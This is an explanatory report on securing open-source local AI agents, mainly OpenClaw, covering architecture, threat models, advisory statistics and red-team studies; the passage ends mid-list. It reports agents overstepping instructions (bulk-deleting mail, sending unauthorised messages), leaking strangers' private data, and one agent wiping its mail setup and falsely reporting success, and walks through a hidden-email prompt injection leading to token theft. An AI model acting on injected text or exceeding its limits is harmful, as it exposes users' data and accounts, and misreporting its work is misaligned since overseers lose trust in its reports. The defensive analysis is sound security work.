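# Security practices for open-source AI agents with access to users' devices and accounts

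## What these agents are and what they can reach

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out. Besides answering questions with text as a chatbot does, an agent can run a command, edit a file or send a message, then use the result to choose its next step. Since late 2025, open-source agents that people install on their own computers and direct by chat message, often from a phone, have spread. The best known is OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began in November 2025. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source code.

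OpenClaw is one of many such agents. Nanobot and PicoClaw are smaller, and Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is OpenClaw's largest rival. Goose and Cline are similar but are mostly for programmers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) expects "Claw" to become the general word for agents that run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging apps, and act both on direct instructions and on a schedule.

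Krebs on Security (2026) observed that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to someone's digital life, including their inbox, calendar, browser, chat apps, and the programs on their machine. Securing such agents is awkward because many of the obvious precautions restrict this access and so make the agents less useful.

### One message, from phone to command line

OpenClaw advertised its second major version with an example errand. A user's brother has asked which iPad the user bought for their father, and the user tells the agent to find out and send the brother the answer. Suppose the user types this request into WhatsApp.

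A messaging service through which people reach the agent, such as WhatsApp, is called a *channel*. An always-running process on the user's computer, the *gateway*, holds the connections to all the channels, with a small adapter for each. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) traced how the code handles an incoming message in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*. The adapter checks the sender against an allowlist of people who may give the agent orders, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and puts it in the gateway's queue. The allowlist check matters because anyone who knows a phone number can send a message to it. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* adds that the adapter first converts every message to a common format, and that the gateway processes each conversation's messages one at a time so that two of them cannot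 produce conflicting actions.

The message now reaches the *runtime*, the program around the model. According to *Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the runtime assembles a prompt from OpenClaw's base instructions, a list of skills, some context files and any settings for this run. A *skill* is an add-on containing instructions, and sometimes code, for a task such as handling a certain mail service. Many come from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. The prompt lists only each skill's name, description and file location, and the model can open the file if it needs the rest.

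The context files include the agent's memory. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these files: SOUL.md, which sets the agent's personality and rules of conduct, and MEMORY.md, which collects what it has learned. Both are plain text in the user's home directory. The model receives the user's request, notes from last month and a stranger's description of a skill as parts of one long text.

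The model may run on the same computer or at an outside company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which raises more privacy concerns. It replies with either an answer or a *tool* call, a structured request that names one of the runtime's abilities and fills in the details. In February 2026, Willison asked an OpenClaw installation to list its tools, and its list included reading, writing and editing files, running shell commands, searching the web and controlling a browser. For the iPad errand, the model would probably request a command that searches the user's email for the receipt.

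The runtime checks that the request has the right form. It handles simple tools, such as reading a file, itself. A shell command goes back through the gateway to another process on the user's machine, which checks it against a list of permitted commands, checks whether it has approval, and runs it. If the operator (the person who installed and configured the agent) has set up a sandbox, the command runs inside a Docker container. Otherwise, according to Suwansathit and colleagues, it runs directly in the computer's shell, with full access to files and other processes.

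The runtime then adds the command's output to the conversation and calls the model again. The model reads the receipt, outputs a call to the tool that sends messages, and finishes. Nous Research's *Agent loop* describes nearly the same cycle for Hermes Agent. By default, the March 2026 version of OpenClaw that Li and colleagues examined set no limit on how many times the cycle could repeat.

OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* explains how phones and other computers can join the gateway as *paired devices* once the operator approves them. The agent may then be able to use a device's camera, record its screen or read its location. Timers and requests from outside services can also start the cycle without anyone sending a message.

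An agent can do damage without any attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. The inbox was so large that the runtime had to condense the conversation to fit the model's limits, and the condensed version left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Yue sent several messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they didn't stop it, and Yue had to run to the computer. The instruction to wait was only in the prompt, and no part of the program enforced it.

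### An installed program, not a library

Programmers were building agents well before OpenClaw, mostly with libraries such as LangChain. A library is code that a developer imports into their own program. The developer writes the rest of the program and decides what the agent may access, which might be one database or only a web page.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that local agents come with the planning loop, the tools and the connections to the computer already in place, and run with all the privileges of the user who started them. If that user can open a folder of tax returns, so can the agent, without anyone having to decide whether it should.

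Every part of the program also has these privileges, including the code that builds prompts, loads skills and checks permissions, so nothing inside the program contains a fault in any one part. These faults are often ordinary mistakes. For example, a skill loader might run a skill's setup code before the permission check. That mistake might do little harm in a program that only displays the weather, but in an agent, Zhang and colleagues argue, a missing check gives untrusted input a direct path to the files and passwords on the machine. Even if the model behaves safely, that path stays open, because the fault is in the code that acts on the model's replies.

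The damage can also spread beyond the computer. Li and colleagues found that the March version stored passwords and access tokens for outside services unencrypted in its configuration files. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester whose findings Krebs on Security reported, warned that an outsider who got into a badly configured control page could read those credentials and months of private conversations, and could then message the operator's contacts as the operator.

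Designers of such agents don't have to build them this way. In a post that Willison quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy singled out an alternative called NanoClaw because its core was only about 4,000 lines long and it ran everything in containers by default. Li and colleagues argue that OpenClaw's setup came from the same choices that let people without technical training install and use it.

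### The vocabulary of security flaws

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone do what the system is supposed to prevent. This definition is only as clear as the project's statement of what it intends to prevent. OpenClaw, for example, assumes one trusted person per agent. A *security advisory* is the formal record of a vulnerability that a project publishes after accepting a report of it. It normally lists the affected versions and the release that fixes them.

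A *CVE number* identifies one flaw in a shared public catalogue. For example, CVE-2026-25253 is a flaw in OpenClaw through which a malicious web page could connect to the gateway on a visitor's computer and take its access tokens. A *CVSS score* rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using standard questions such as whether the attacker needs an account. This flaw scored 8.8, which is high but below the critical threshold of 9.0. A *CWE number* identifies a type of mistake, such as CWE-94, code injection, in which outside data becomes part of the code a program runs.

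Many advisories never receive a CVE number, and trackers count different things. For April 2026, Li and colleagues report more than 100 tracked advisories and more than ten CVEs for OpenClaw, while Suwansathit and colleagues analysed 470 advisories. A count of "vulnerabilities" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it includes.

*Least privilege* is the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. For the iPad errand, the agent would get permission only to search one mailbox and write to one brother. *Prompt injection* is text from an outside source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, an email the agent opens while looking for the receipt might tell it to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger. If the model complies, it produces an ordinary tool call, which the runtime cannot reliably distinguish from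 one the user wanted.

### From WhatsApp relay to foundation

Willison reconstructed OpenClaw's early history from the changing first line of its README file. On 24 November 2025 the project was called Warelay, a command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. It became CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot only in January 2026, although both Li and colleagues and Suwansathit and colleagues give Clawdbot as the name at release. Most accounts mention the two renamings that followed. Clawdbot became Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic, whose model is called Claude, raised trademark concerns. By 30 January the project was called OpenClaw.

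By then it was growing extremely fast. GitHub users can mark a project with a star. Willison recorded more than 114,000 stars for OpenClaw around the start of February and 196,000 on 15 February. Li and colleagues give 60,000 for 2 February, perhaps because they counted only stars since the last renaming. By their figures, OpenClaw reached 250,829 on 3 March and overtook React, a web programming library that had been gaining stars for ten years. OpenClaw passed 360,000 in late April. In September ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), a machine-written news summary, put OpenClaw at roughly 389,000 and Hermes Agent at 243,000.

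Stars measure attention, and a person can award one without installing anything. Figures for actual use are less reliable. Li and colleagues report more than three million monthly users in late April. The project later claimed 4.5 million "new claws" every week without defining a claw, so that figure can't be treated as a number of people.

On 15 February 2026 Steinberger announced plans to join OpenAI and hand the project to an independent foundation. By that summer the foundation existed as an American non-profit. When announcing the foundation, OpenClaw promised to keep the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, and introduced the project's first full-time staff. Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions. OpenAI employs Steinberger, is a major donor, and gives the project access to its models.

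InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) notes that version 2.0, officially numbered 2026.8.1, followed at the end of August. It simplified installation, rebuilt the browser app and let several people share an agent's work. Its 933 contributors supplied over 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), about half of all those the project had ever merged. Before version 2.0, the project had published 106 releases in 230 days.

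Development has since sped up, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups. Companies are now building on the code. Microsoft uses it in Scout, an agent for businesses, and Nvidia packages it with a more confined runtime as NemoClaw. In late November, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) summarised an interview in which the foundation's chief architect, Vincent Koc, discussed the effort to attract large companies. OpenClaw began as one person's weekend project, but it now has to satisfy corporate security departments as well as hobbyists.

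### Open code and few hands

Anyone can inspect open-source code or fork it, which means copying it and developing the copy separately. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 derivatives of OpenClaw. A flaw in the original can end up in every fork, and each fork stays vulnerable until its maintainers add the fix. Attackers can read the code too, and a published fix shows them where to look on machines that have not yet been updated.

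Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because it was open, which let outsiders find problems and help fix them. That seems right, but someone also has to read the reports outsiders send. Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw attracted many researchers when it lacked a mature process for handling their reports, and that a second wave of reports arrived while maintainers were still merging fixes for the first. Li and colleagues say it had no security response team during those weeks.

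The people doing this work were mostly volunteers. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) described them as trying to keep up with the demands of a fast-changing kind of product, and Steinberger has written that most maintainers have day jobs. Some companies now lend staff, and the foundation's first paid team included six engineers. Version 2.0 alone involved roughly 300 code changes a day for nearly two months.

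## Threat modelling: who is trusted and what counts as a breach

If a maintainer confirms a report that a stranger's email can make OpenClaw run commands, the project's *threat model* determines whether this counts as a vulnerability. A threat model is a written account of what the software protects, from whom, and which parties it trusts.

A threat model can start from the attackers. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each attacker by identity, abilities and aims. The attacker might be a person who sends the agent WhatsApp messages, someone who writes a web page the agent will open, or a developer who uploads a skill. Each attack has preconditions. For example, hidden instructions on a web page work only if the agent reads that page. When several people share an agent, one of them can be the attacker, so the same program may need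 a different threat model in an office than on one person's laptop.

### Following the data

Zhang and colleagues started from the code instead, drawing a data-flow diagram of OpenClaw's runtime that shows where data enters, which components handle it and where it leaves. They marked the *trust boundaries*, where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and the program has to check it. The three main boundaries were where user input enters the agent's core, where the core hands work to tools and skills, and where the agent contacts outside services.

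At each boundary, an auditor can ask what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two. At the boundary between the core and the tools, for example, the data might be a file path in the model's reply, and the privileged operation is opening that file. The component between them is the dispatcher, the code that turns the model's request into an action. With all three answers, the auditor knows which code to read.

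The project had also drafted its own *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*. The version dated 4 February (OpenClaw, 2026) marks five boundaries: access through channels, separation between sessions (conversations with their own history), tool execution, outside content, and the supply of skills. For each threat, it lists the existing protection and the remaining risk. For example, file permissions were the only protection against theft of access tokens, and the draft rates the remaining risk as high. It also lists the most important source files, such as the one that decides whether a command needs approval.

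### Six kinds of threat, five questions

Zhang and colleagues then went through the boundaries with STRIDE, a standard checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat:

- *Spoofing* is pretending to be someone else, such as the operator.
- *Tampering* is altering data, or using data to alter what the program does.
- *Repudiation* is being able to deny an action because no reliable record of it exists.
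- *Information disclosure* is a leak of private data.
- *Denial of service* is making a system unusable, often by exhausting its resources.
- *Elevation of privilege* is gaining more access than the rules allow.

The method keeps four of the six STRIDE threat categories. It omits denial of service because resource exhaustion generally appears only while a program is running, and the method reads source code without running it. It omits repudiation because that concerns the integrity of logs. It splits tampering in two because hostile text can do harm when it enters the prompt and again when it steers a tool, and different code handles each. The result is five categories of flaw, each with a yes/no condition that the code should check before it proceeds.

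| Category of flaw | STRIDE threat | Code to inspect | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Tampering | Prompt builder, memory writer | Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions? |
| Tool and skill execution | Tampering | Tool dispatcher, skill loader | Is this input safe to execute? |
| Permission and isolation | Elevation of privilege | Permission check before an action, sandbox | Does the action stay within its sandbox, folder and size limits? |
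| Network and communication | Information disclosure | Network client, logging code | Is this address, log line or error message safe to emit? |
| Authentication and authorization | Spoofing | Permission check at the point of entry | May this caller use this function? |

To classify a flaw, an auditor goes down the table and stops at the first check that the code lacks.

Developers repeatedly got the authorization question wrong, even though it sounds like the easiest. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a flaw in OpenClaw's adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that gives each user a permanent ID and a display name the user can change at any time. OpenClaw accepted a match on either, so anyone who changed their display name to "alice" passed a check meant for the user whose ID was alice. The project's automated tests passed because they tested whether matching by name worked. The developers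 hadn't considered that an attacker could choose the name. The adapters for Telegram, Discord, Matrix and several other services had the same flaw, each in its own code for checking senders.

A project's own threat model should keep resource exhaustion and repudiation, the two threats that Zhang and colleagues dropped. OpenClaw's February draft rates resource exhaustion as a high risk because the program had no limit on requests per sender. Repudiation becomes important once several people use one agent.

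### An email with hidden instructions

Suppose the agent in the iPad errand is allowed to run shell commands. The operator asks for the receipt, and the inbox also contains a stranger's email that looks like a delivery notice. Below the notice, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to download and run a script.

The sender allowlist doesn't help here because it checks who gives the agent orders, and the operator gave this one. The stranger's text arrives later, as the result of a search the operator wanted.

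The runtime has to add that result to the prompt, so the first question is how it handles the prompt. OpenClaw wraps outside content in tags and attaches a security notice, but the February draft rates the remaining risk as high because a model may ignore the notice. If the model follows the hidden text, it replies with a request to run a shell command. The dispatcher could then refuse the command if it is not on the allowlist, or show it to the operator for approval.

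If neither protection is on, the damage depends on isolation. In a container without the user's files, the script can steal little. If it runs directly in the user's shell, it can read the folder that holds the access tokens and send them to the attacker over its own connection. That connection bypasses the runtime's network client, so the client's checks don't apply. Asking whether the session was authorized doesn't help either, because the operator did start it.

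Only the tags and the notice depend on the model behaving well. The command check and the container work the same way whether or not the email has fooled the model, so effort is better put into them.

### The stages of an attack

Suwansathit and colleagues divide an attack by time, into six stages. The email passes through them as follows:

1. *Initial access*: the email reaches the inbox.
2. *Context manipulation*: the model reads the hidden instruction, and its next reply serves the attacker.
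3. *Execution*: the runtime runs the command.
4. *Credential access*: the script reads the tokens.
5. *Privilege escalation*: the attacker uses a token to add commands to the permitted list.
6. *Impact*: the attacker copies private files or installs a back door.

In ordinary intrusions, attackers often escalate their privileges by attacking the operating system, but Suwansathit and colleagues found that with agents they often do so by rewriting the rules about what the agent may run.

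Five of the stages come from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. Context manipulation was added because ATT&CK had no equivalent. At this stage the attacker only supplies text for the model to read, without running any code or getting past any check.

Suwansathit and colleagues' new contribution was to give prompt injection a place in the sequence of an intrusion. The technique was already in ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OpenClaw's February draft cites the ATLAS entries for it, and MITRE (2026) used ATLAS that same month to classify reported OpenClaw incidents.

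They also charted which parts of OpenClaw an attacker can exploit at each stage. Messaging channels are exposed at the first two stages and the container only at the last two, so a project that hardens only one of them leaves most stages open. Communication between agents is exposed at all six, because one compromised agent can pass hostile text to another.

### One trust boundary per gateway

The February draft declared nothing out of scope. A small team can hardly sustain that position, because anyone who gets an agent to do something undesirable can report it as a vulnerability. The project has since adopted a much narrower scope.

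OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows one trust boundary per gateway, containing either a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent shares access to its tools. Anyone who has logged in to the gateway as an operator or can edit its configuration folder counts as trusted. OpenClaw doesn't promise to protect people inside the boundary from each other. People who need that protection should run separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

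Trusting whoever can edit the folder is reasonable only if the computer's other users can't access it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model*, which uses a different method, MAESTRO, rates a folder that other accounts can read as a critical threat. Restricting the folder's permissions to its owner fixes this, and OpenClaw's built-in security audit checks those permissions.

The February draft treats the separation between sessions as a trust boundary, but the current model does not. The gateway now uses a session's identifier only to match a message to its conversation, and the identifier gives nobody any rights. When maintainers added this rule to OpenClaw's docs, they wrote that one operator seeing another's data on the same gateway was expected.

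The trust model also puts defences in order: identity, then scope, then the model. The operator first decides who can talk to the agent, then where it can act and with which tools. Last, the operator assumes that an attacker can manipulate the model, and limits the damage this could do. The order makes sense because a check on a sender's ID, unlike an instruction in the prompt, works whatever the model outputs. As the email attack shows, though, the identity check does not help when the hostile text arrives in something the agent fetches. Protection then depends almost entirely on the limits on scope.

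### "Not vulnerabilities by design"

The same page lists findings that maintainers will close without action. These include attacks by one user of a shared gateway on another, missing web protections on a gateway that only its own computer can reach, and prompt injection that doesn't also get past a permission rule, a login or a sandbox. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without an approval prompt, and the project doesn't count this as a vulnerability either.

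Steinberger, writing on OpenClaw's website, called the security policy "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox". Between 10 January and 30 April 2026 the project recorded 1,309 security advisories, and maintainers closed 746 of them as invalid. Some reports showed only that an agent runs commands, or that a person who already holds the access token can use it. With a published list of rules, a maintainer can point to a rule instead of arguing each case, and two volunteers are more likely to reach the same decision. Researchers can also check the list before writing a report.

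However, the number of closed reports is a poor measure of the program's safety, because a project can reject more reports by assuming more trust, without changing any code.

Under this list, whether the report about the stranger's email describes a vulnerability depends on the operator's settings. If the operator had left commands unrestricted, the attack bypassed no check, and a maintainer would close the report. If the operator had set an allowlist and the email's hidden instruction contained a command that got past it, the same email would reveal a vulnerability. So the fewer limits an installation has, the fewer things count as a breach of it. This is consistent, but it makes the project's choice of defaults matter a great deal.

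Two accepted flaws show how maintainers apply this distinction. *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a way for the AI model to change the gateway's protected settings. Maintainers kept the severity at high even though only the owner could reach the function involved, because the project's trust model treats the owner as trusted but not the AI model. They replaced a list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones. OSV's *CVE-2026-35636* (2026) describes a flaw that let a sandboxed session reach the sessions around it, because the code looked up a session before checking whether the caller was allowed to see it. It scored 7.1, also high. Sessions aren't a trust boundary between people, but this flaw still counted because the program failed to enforce a limit it had set.

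### Agents of Chaos

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied what happens when people outside the circle of trust can talk to an agent. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) rented in the cloud. The agents had email accounts and access to servers on Discord, a group-chat service. They could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers used the agents over two weeks, and many tried to make them fail.

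The team collected cases rather than measuring how often attacks succeed, because one working attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They recorded eleven failures and five cases in which the attack didn't work, one of which was a request for help with forging email.

Several of the successful attacks took no technical skill. One researcher, who didn't own the agent Ash, complained to it about a lost email, claimed to be running out of time and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash supplied a file listing the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. In another test, the team planted a fictional owner's social security number and bank details in a mailbox. The agent Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email.

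Other failures were closer to accidents. A researcher pressed Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped the local setup of its mail program and reported success. The email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the mail program. In another case, a request to monitor a file led to two scripts running with nothing to stop them, a small case of the resource exhaustion that OpenClaw's February draft had predicted.

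Steinberger objected that the team had run the agents with administrator rights, guardrails disabled and no sandbox, and had presented the results as what every user gets. Steinberger also cited the rule of one trusted person per agent.

Much of this is fair. In a revised text, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they departed from the default settings and didn't follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which untrusted people should have no direct access to a channel such as Discord. They now call the setup "homebrewed". In the original version, they disclosed the unrestricted shell access but not the conflict with the recommendations, and described the tests as matching situations that public agents would inevitably face. On the study's website, they add that the agents had a mandate to help any researcher who asked. Some of the agents' compliance was therefore what they had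 been instructed to do.

The complaint about guardrails is less convincing. An agent needs only to read the mailbox and send a reply to leak those emails, and any email assistant can do both. Administrator rights made no difference, and a sandbox around the shell wouldn't have prevented the leak. Ordinary users may lack these guardrails too. OpenClaw's February draft rates unauthorised commands as a critical remaining risk because they could run outside a sandbox, and it recommends making the sandbox the default. The virtual machines also kept the test agents away from anyone's personal files, unlike an ordinary laptop installation.

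An allowlist that kept strangers out of the chat would have prevented the disclosures. The study is therefore good evidence for OpenClaw's rule that everyone who can message an agent can use its tools. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that only its owner can message. The team did not compare these results with results under the recommended settings, so nobody knows how many of the eleven failures would still have happened.

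### Shared sessions

People were always likely to share these agents. *From Laptop to Organization* (United Nations University, 2026) warned that OpenClaw's design for a single user becomes a security failure when an organisation adopts it. By default, it explained, all conversations shared one context, so one employee could see another's history, files and keys.

OpenClaw 2.0 made sharing an official feature. The developers had wanted to hand tasks to each other without losing what the agent already knew, and shared cloud sessions let them do this. OpenClaw announced the release with an invitation to go "multiplayer with your family or team".

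An OpenClaw session now has a creator, an owner and a list of participants, and it can be shared, read-only, open to suggestions or a draft. *Multi-user mode* describes ownership, sidebar visibility and presence indicators as "usability features, not security boundaries". Administrators can always see other people's drafts, and anyone who can operate an agent can make it do whatever it is able to do. Records of who asked for what are incomplete because the program can merge several people's messages into one turn. If a shared agent deletes a folder, the history may show who took part in the session but not who gave the order, which is repudiation in the STRIDE sense.

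An operator can define roles that limit which sessions and agents each person may use. According to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, these limits are off by default and only organise work among people who already trust each other. People who don't trust each other still need separate gateways. OpenClaw has a command that creates an isolated gateway for each customer or group, but labels it experimental.

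In September, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* widened access further. If an operator had left certain settings blank, agents could now read and search other agents' conversations, including those of other users. The release notes included a warning near the top for operators to review their settings before upgrading. Seven months earlier, OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026) had recorded a medium-severity advisory, partly because the session-reading tools gave more access than some operators of shared agents intended. Much the same access is now the default, and the list of non-vulnerabilities covers it.

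There is a reasonable case for OpenClaw's position. Operating systems already separate accounts, and that separation has been tested for decades. A second layer of separation, inside a program that changes hundreds of times a day, would probably leak, and people would rely on it anyway. It is better to state the limit openly than to pretend to offer a boundary. Steinberger also points out that most of the project's hardening already addresses threats from multiple users, which most people never face, and that some of it took features away from ordinary users.

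But a stated limit is fair only if people can respect it while using the product as its makers promote it. Someone with a personal agent can easily keep strangers off the channel, so I think Steinberger has the stronger argument about the Discord servers. Respecting the limit is harder for a family or team that shares an agent, as the makers invite them to. Its members may trust each other to plan a holiday or finish a project, but not to read each other's medical or salary correspondence. They could run separate gateways, but they would lose the easy handover that was their reason for sharing.

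An attacker could exploit the September default even if every member were trustworthy. Suppose one of them asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions. If that agent has its tools and no sandbox, the default lets it search everyone else's transcripts. OpenClaw tells operators to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model and to limit the damage, but here its own default increases the damage. Under the current list, a maintainer could still close a report of this attack because the attack doesn't bypass any check.

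This risk is foreseeable, and the project has left it to users who may never read the release notes. Operators can reduce it by limiting each agent to its own sessions, and OpenClaw could make that the default when people with different levels of trust appear to share a gateway. Its security audit already looks for signs of such sharing and raises its warning about this setting when it finds them.

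## Choosing which components to secure first

A threat model shows where an attacker could get in, but a few volunteers can't secure every entry point at once. They can rank components by who can reach them, what privileges they have and how many other components rely on them.

OpenClaw's gateway ranks high on all three criteria. Anyone who can connect to it can try to attack it, it passes commands to the process that runs them, and the channels, the runtime and every paired device trust what it forwards. A channel adapter is often easier to reach, but a fault in the Telegram adapter affects only Telegram users. An attacker can try to break out of the sandbox only after getting code to run inside it, but the sandbox still deserves early attention because little else separates that code from the user's files.

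Every part of a local agent runs with all the user's privileges, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, so the code that formats dates has the same privileges as the code that starts containers. It is more useful to compare what an outsider's data can make each part do, and how many checks the data must pass first.

The number of dependent parts matters because attackers can combine flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three flaws in the gateway and the process that runs commands, none of them critical. Together, they let an attacker go from one tool call to running any command on the host computer. A team that fixed flaws in order of severity score could have left all three until after flaws that gave attackers no way to reach other components.

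### 470 advisories by component

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories by the part of OpenClaw that an attacker would exploit. Researchers filed the advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, in three waves: 73 from a coordinated audit, 150 in the last twelve days of February, and 247 after that. Comparison with an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories from February shows how their distribution across components changed.

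| Component | February | April | Share in February | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Channels | 35 | 119 | 18.4% | 25.3% |
| Command rules | 46 | 77 | 24.2% | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 | 21.1% | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Model's context | 5 | 11 | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider, other agents | 0 | 6 | 0% | 1.3% |
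| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% | 100% |

A team that set its priorities by February's advisory counts would have started with the command rules, the code that decides which shell commands the agent may run. By April, the command rules had fallen to third place because the gateway and the channels accounted for 165 of the 280 new advisories. The command rules hadn't become safer, since researchers had found 31 more flaws in them.

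The number of findings in a component is also a poor guide to how serious the next one will be. Of the 121 gateway findings, 7 were critical and 47 high, so 54 (45%) were severe. Of the 39 container boundary findings, 2 were critical and 14 high, so 16 (41%) were severe. The gateway had three times as many findings, but a random finding from either component was about equally likely to be severe. If two more of the 39 container findings had been rated high, the container's share would have been larger than the gateway's.

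Both shares are above the project's average. Of the 446 advisories in the overlapping set that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 146 (about a third) were high or critical. But neither share is unusual for open-source software. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that 50.3% of comparable GitHub-reviewed advisories were high or critical.

Many findings can come from one mistake. Of February's 35 channel advisories, 13 came from adapters that trusted a name the sender could change, the flaw described earlier in the Nextcloud Talk adapter. Another 10 came from adapters that didn't verify that a message came from the messaging service, and 12 from adapters that leaked credentials or passed on unsafe content. The 15 adapters had no shared code for checking identity, so each developer could make the same error. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function, audited once, would have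 prevented all 13 name flaws. They also trace most of the problems with command rules to the assumption that the program can tell what a command will do by reading its text.

Maintainers should therefore group reports by cause before ranking them. Grouping also makes it easier to see how much work a repair takes. The channel fixes mostly deleted code, while the fix for one container escape added 691 lines. When two components are equally exposed, it makes sense to start with the one that takes less work to fix.

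### Why eleven findings can hide a large risk

The model's context, meaning everything it reads during a session, accounts for 11 of the 470 advisories. That seems surprisingly low, since prompt injection happens there.

OpenClaw's rules explain part of this. They don't count prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, so a successful attack may never become an advisory. The existing advisories concern particular paths into the prompt. In one case, the program copied a Slack channel's description into the model's base instructions. Fixing that path doesn't stop the model from following instructions that arrive by another path. Suwansathit and colleagues add that a manipulated model may request a tool it is allowed to use, in which case the permission check doesn't block the request.

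Direct tests suggest a much larger problem. OpenClaw passed only 57% of the prompt injection tests in an audit by Chen and colleagues, which Jin and colleagues cite.

Counts also depend on where researchers look. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) describes an automated search that started from a known way around OpenClaw's list of permitted commands and looked for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the program. It found another way around the list and a similar gap in the code for Discord voice channels. A search that started from a flaw in the agent's memory would probably have added findings to a different row of the table. Communication between agents has only one advisory. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the low number to how new the feature is, but they consider the feature exploitable at every stage of an attack.

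Publicity also affects the severity labels on reports. On OpenClaw's website, Steinberger called every CVE against the project "a career trophy". Of the 109 reports marked critical, maintainers had closed 95 as invalid by the end of April. A team that sorted its queue by those labels would have spent its first days mostly on reports that led to no fix.

Attack tests avoid some of this bias because the testers decide in advance what to attack, but their rankings also differ. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, averaged over several models, stopped 61% of attempts to steal credentials or data but only 17% of attempts to escape the sandbox. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks succeeded against QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw. Attempts to get at credentials succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 27%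 for attempts to gain initial access.

Credential protection is thus among the best defences in one test and among the worst in the other. The tests covered different products and attacks, and an approval layer with specific patterns for spotting attempts to read login keys improved the result in the first. A project would do better to run such tests on its own code than to rely on a ranking based on another agent.

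### What users and developers report

Advisories mostly concern faults in code, so they leave out much of what goes wrong when people install and run an agent. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines public complaints instead. The team collected more than 25,000 posts published on 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162. The team also kept 180 of the 358 issues with a security label in OpenClaw's GitHub repository.

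Each report was matched to the standard CWE types of weakness, and a label was used only when the report contained evidence for it. This produced 521 instances of 59 types. Access problems accounted for 184 instances (35.3%), including open gateways, weak logins and agents that acted beyond their permissions. One user complained that an agent had sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Exposure of private data came next with 96 instances (18.4%), then injection with 87 (16.7%) and unsafe execution, often through skills, with 61 (11.7%). The rest were poorly protected secrets, network exposure, uncontrolled resource use and weak monitoring.

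Security advisories also support the finding about access. Among the 446 that Zhang and colleagues examined, the most common type of mistake was authorisation bypass, with 77 cases, followed by path traversal (tricking a program into opening a file outside the permitted folder), with 31. User complaints and flaws confirmed by maintainers have different biases, so their agreement makes access a fairly safe place to start.

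The percentages are less reliable. Akhond and colleagues treat the reports as concerns rather than confirmed vulnerabilities, and warn that the numbers don't measure how common each problem is among users. Companies that run OpenClaw privately rarely describe their failures on Reddit, and people can't report data leaks they don't notice. The total also leans towards what Reddit users worry about, because Reddit posts yielded about two weaknesses each (329 from 162 posts), compared with about one for each GitHub issue (192 from 180). One post about exposed gateways received five labels.

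Such reports are more useful for finding problems that would never become advisories. One user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens (the units of text by which model providers charge) in six hours. Another user complained that without a log, nobody could find out what the agent had done. These cases match the STRIDE threats of resource exhaustion and repudiation.

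Akhond and colleagues also extracted 543 suggested remedies from the comments under the Reddit posts and grouped them into seven strategies:

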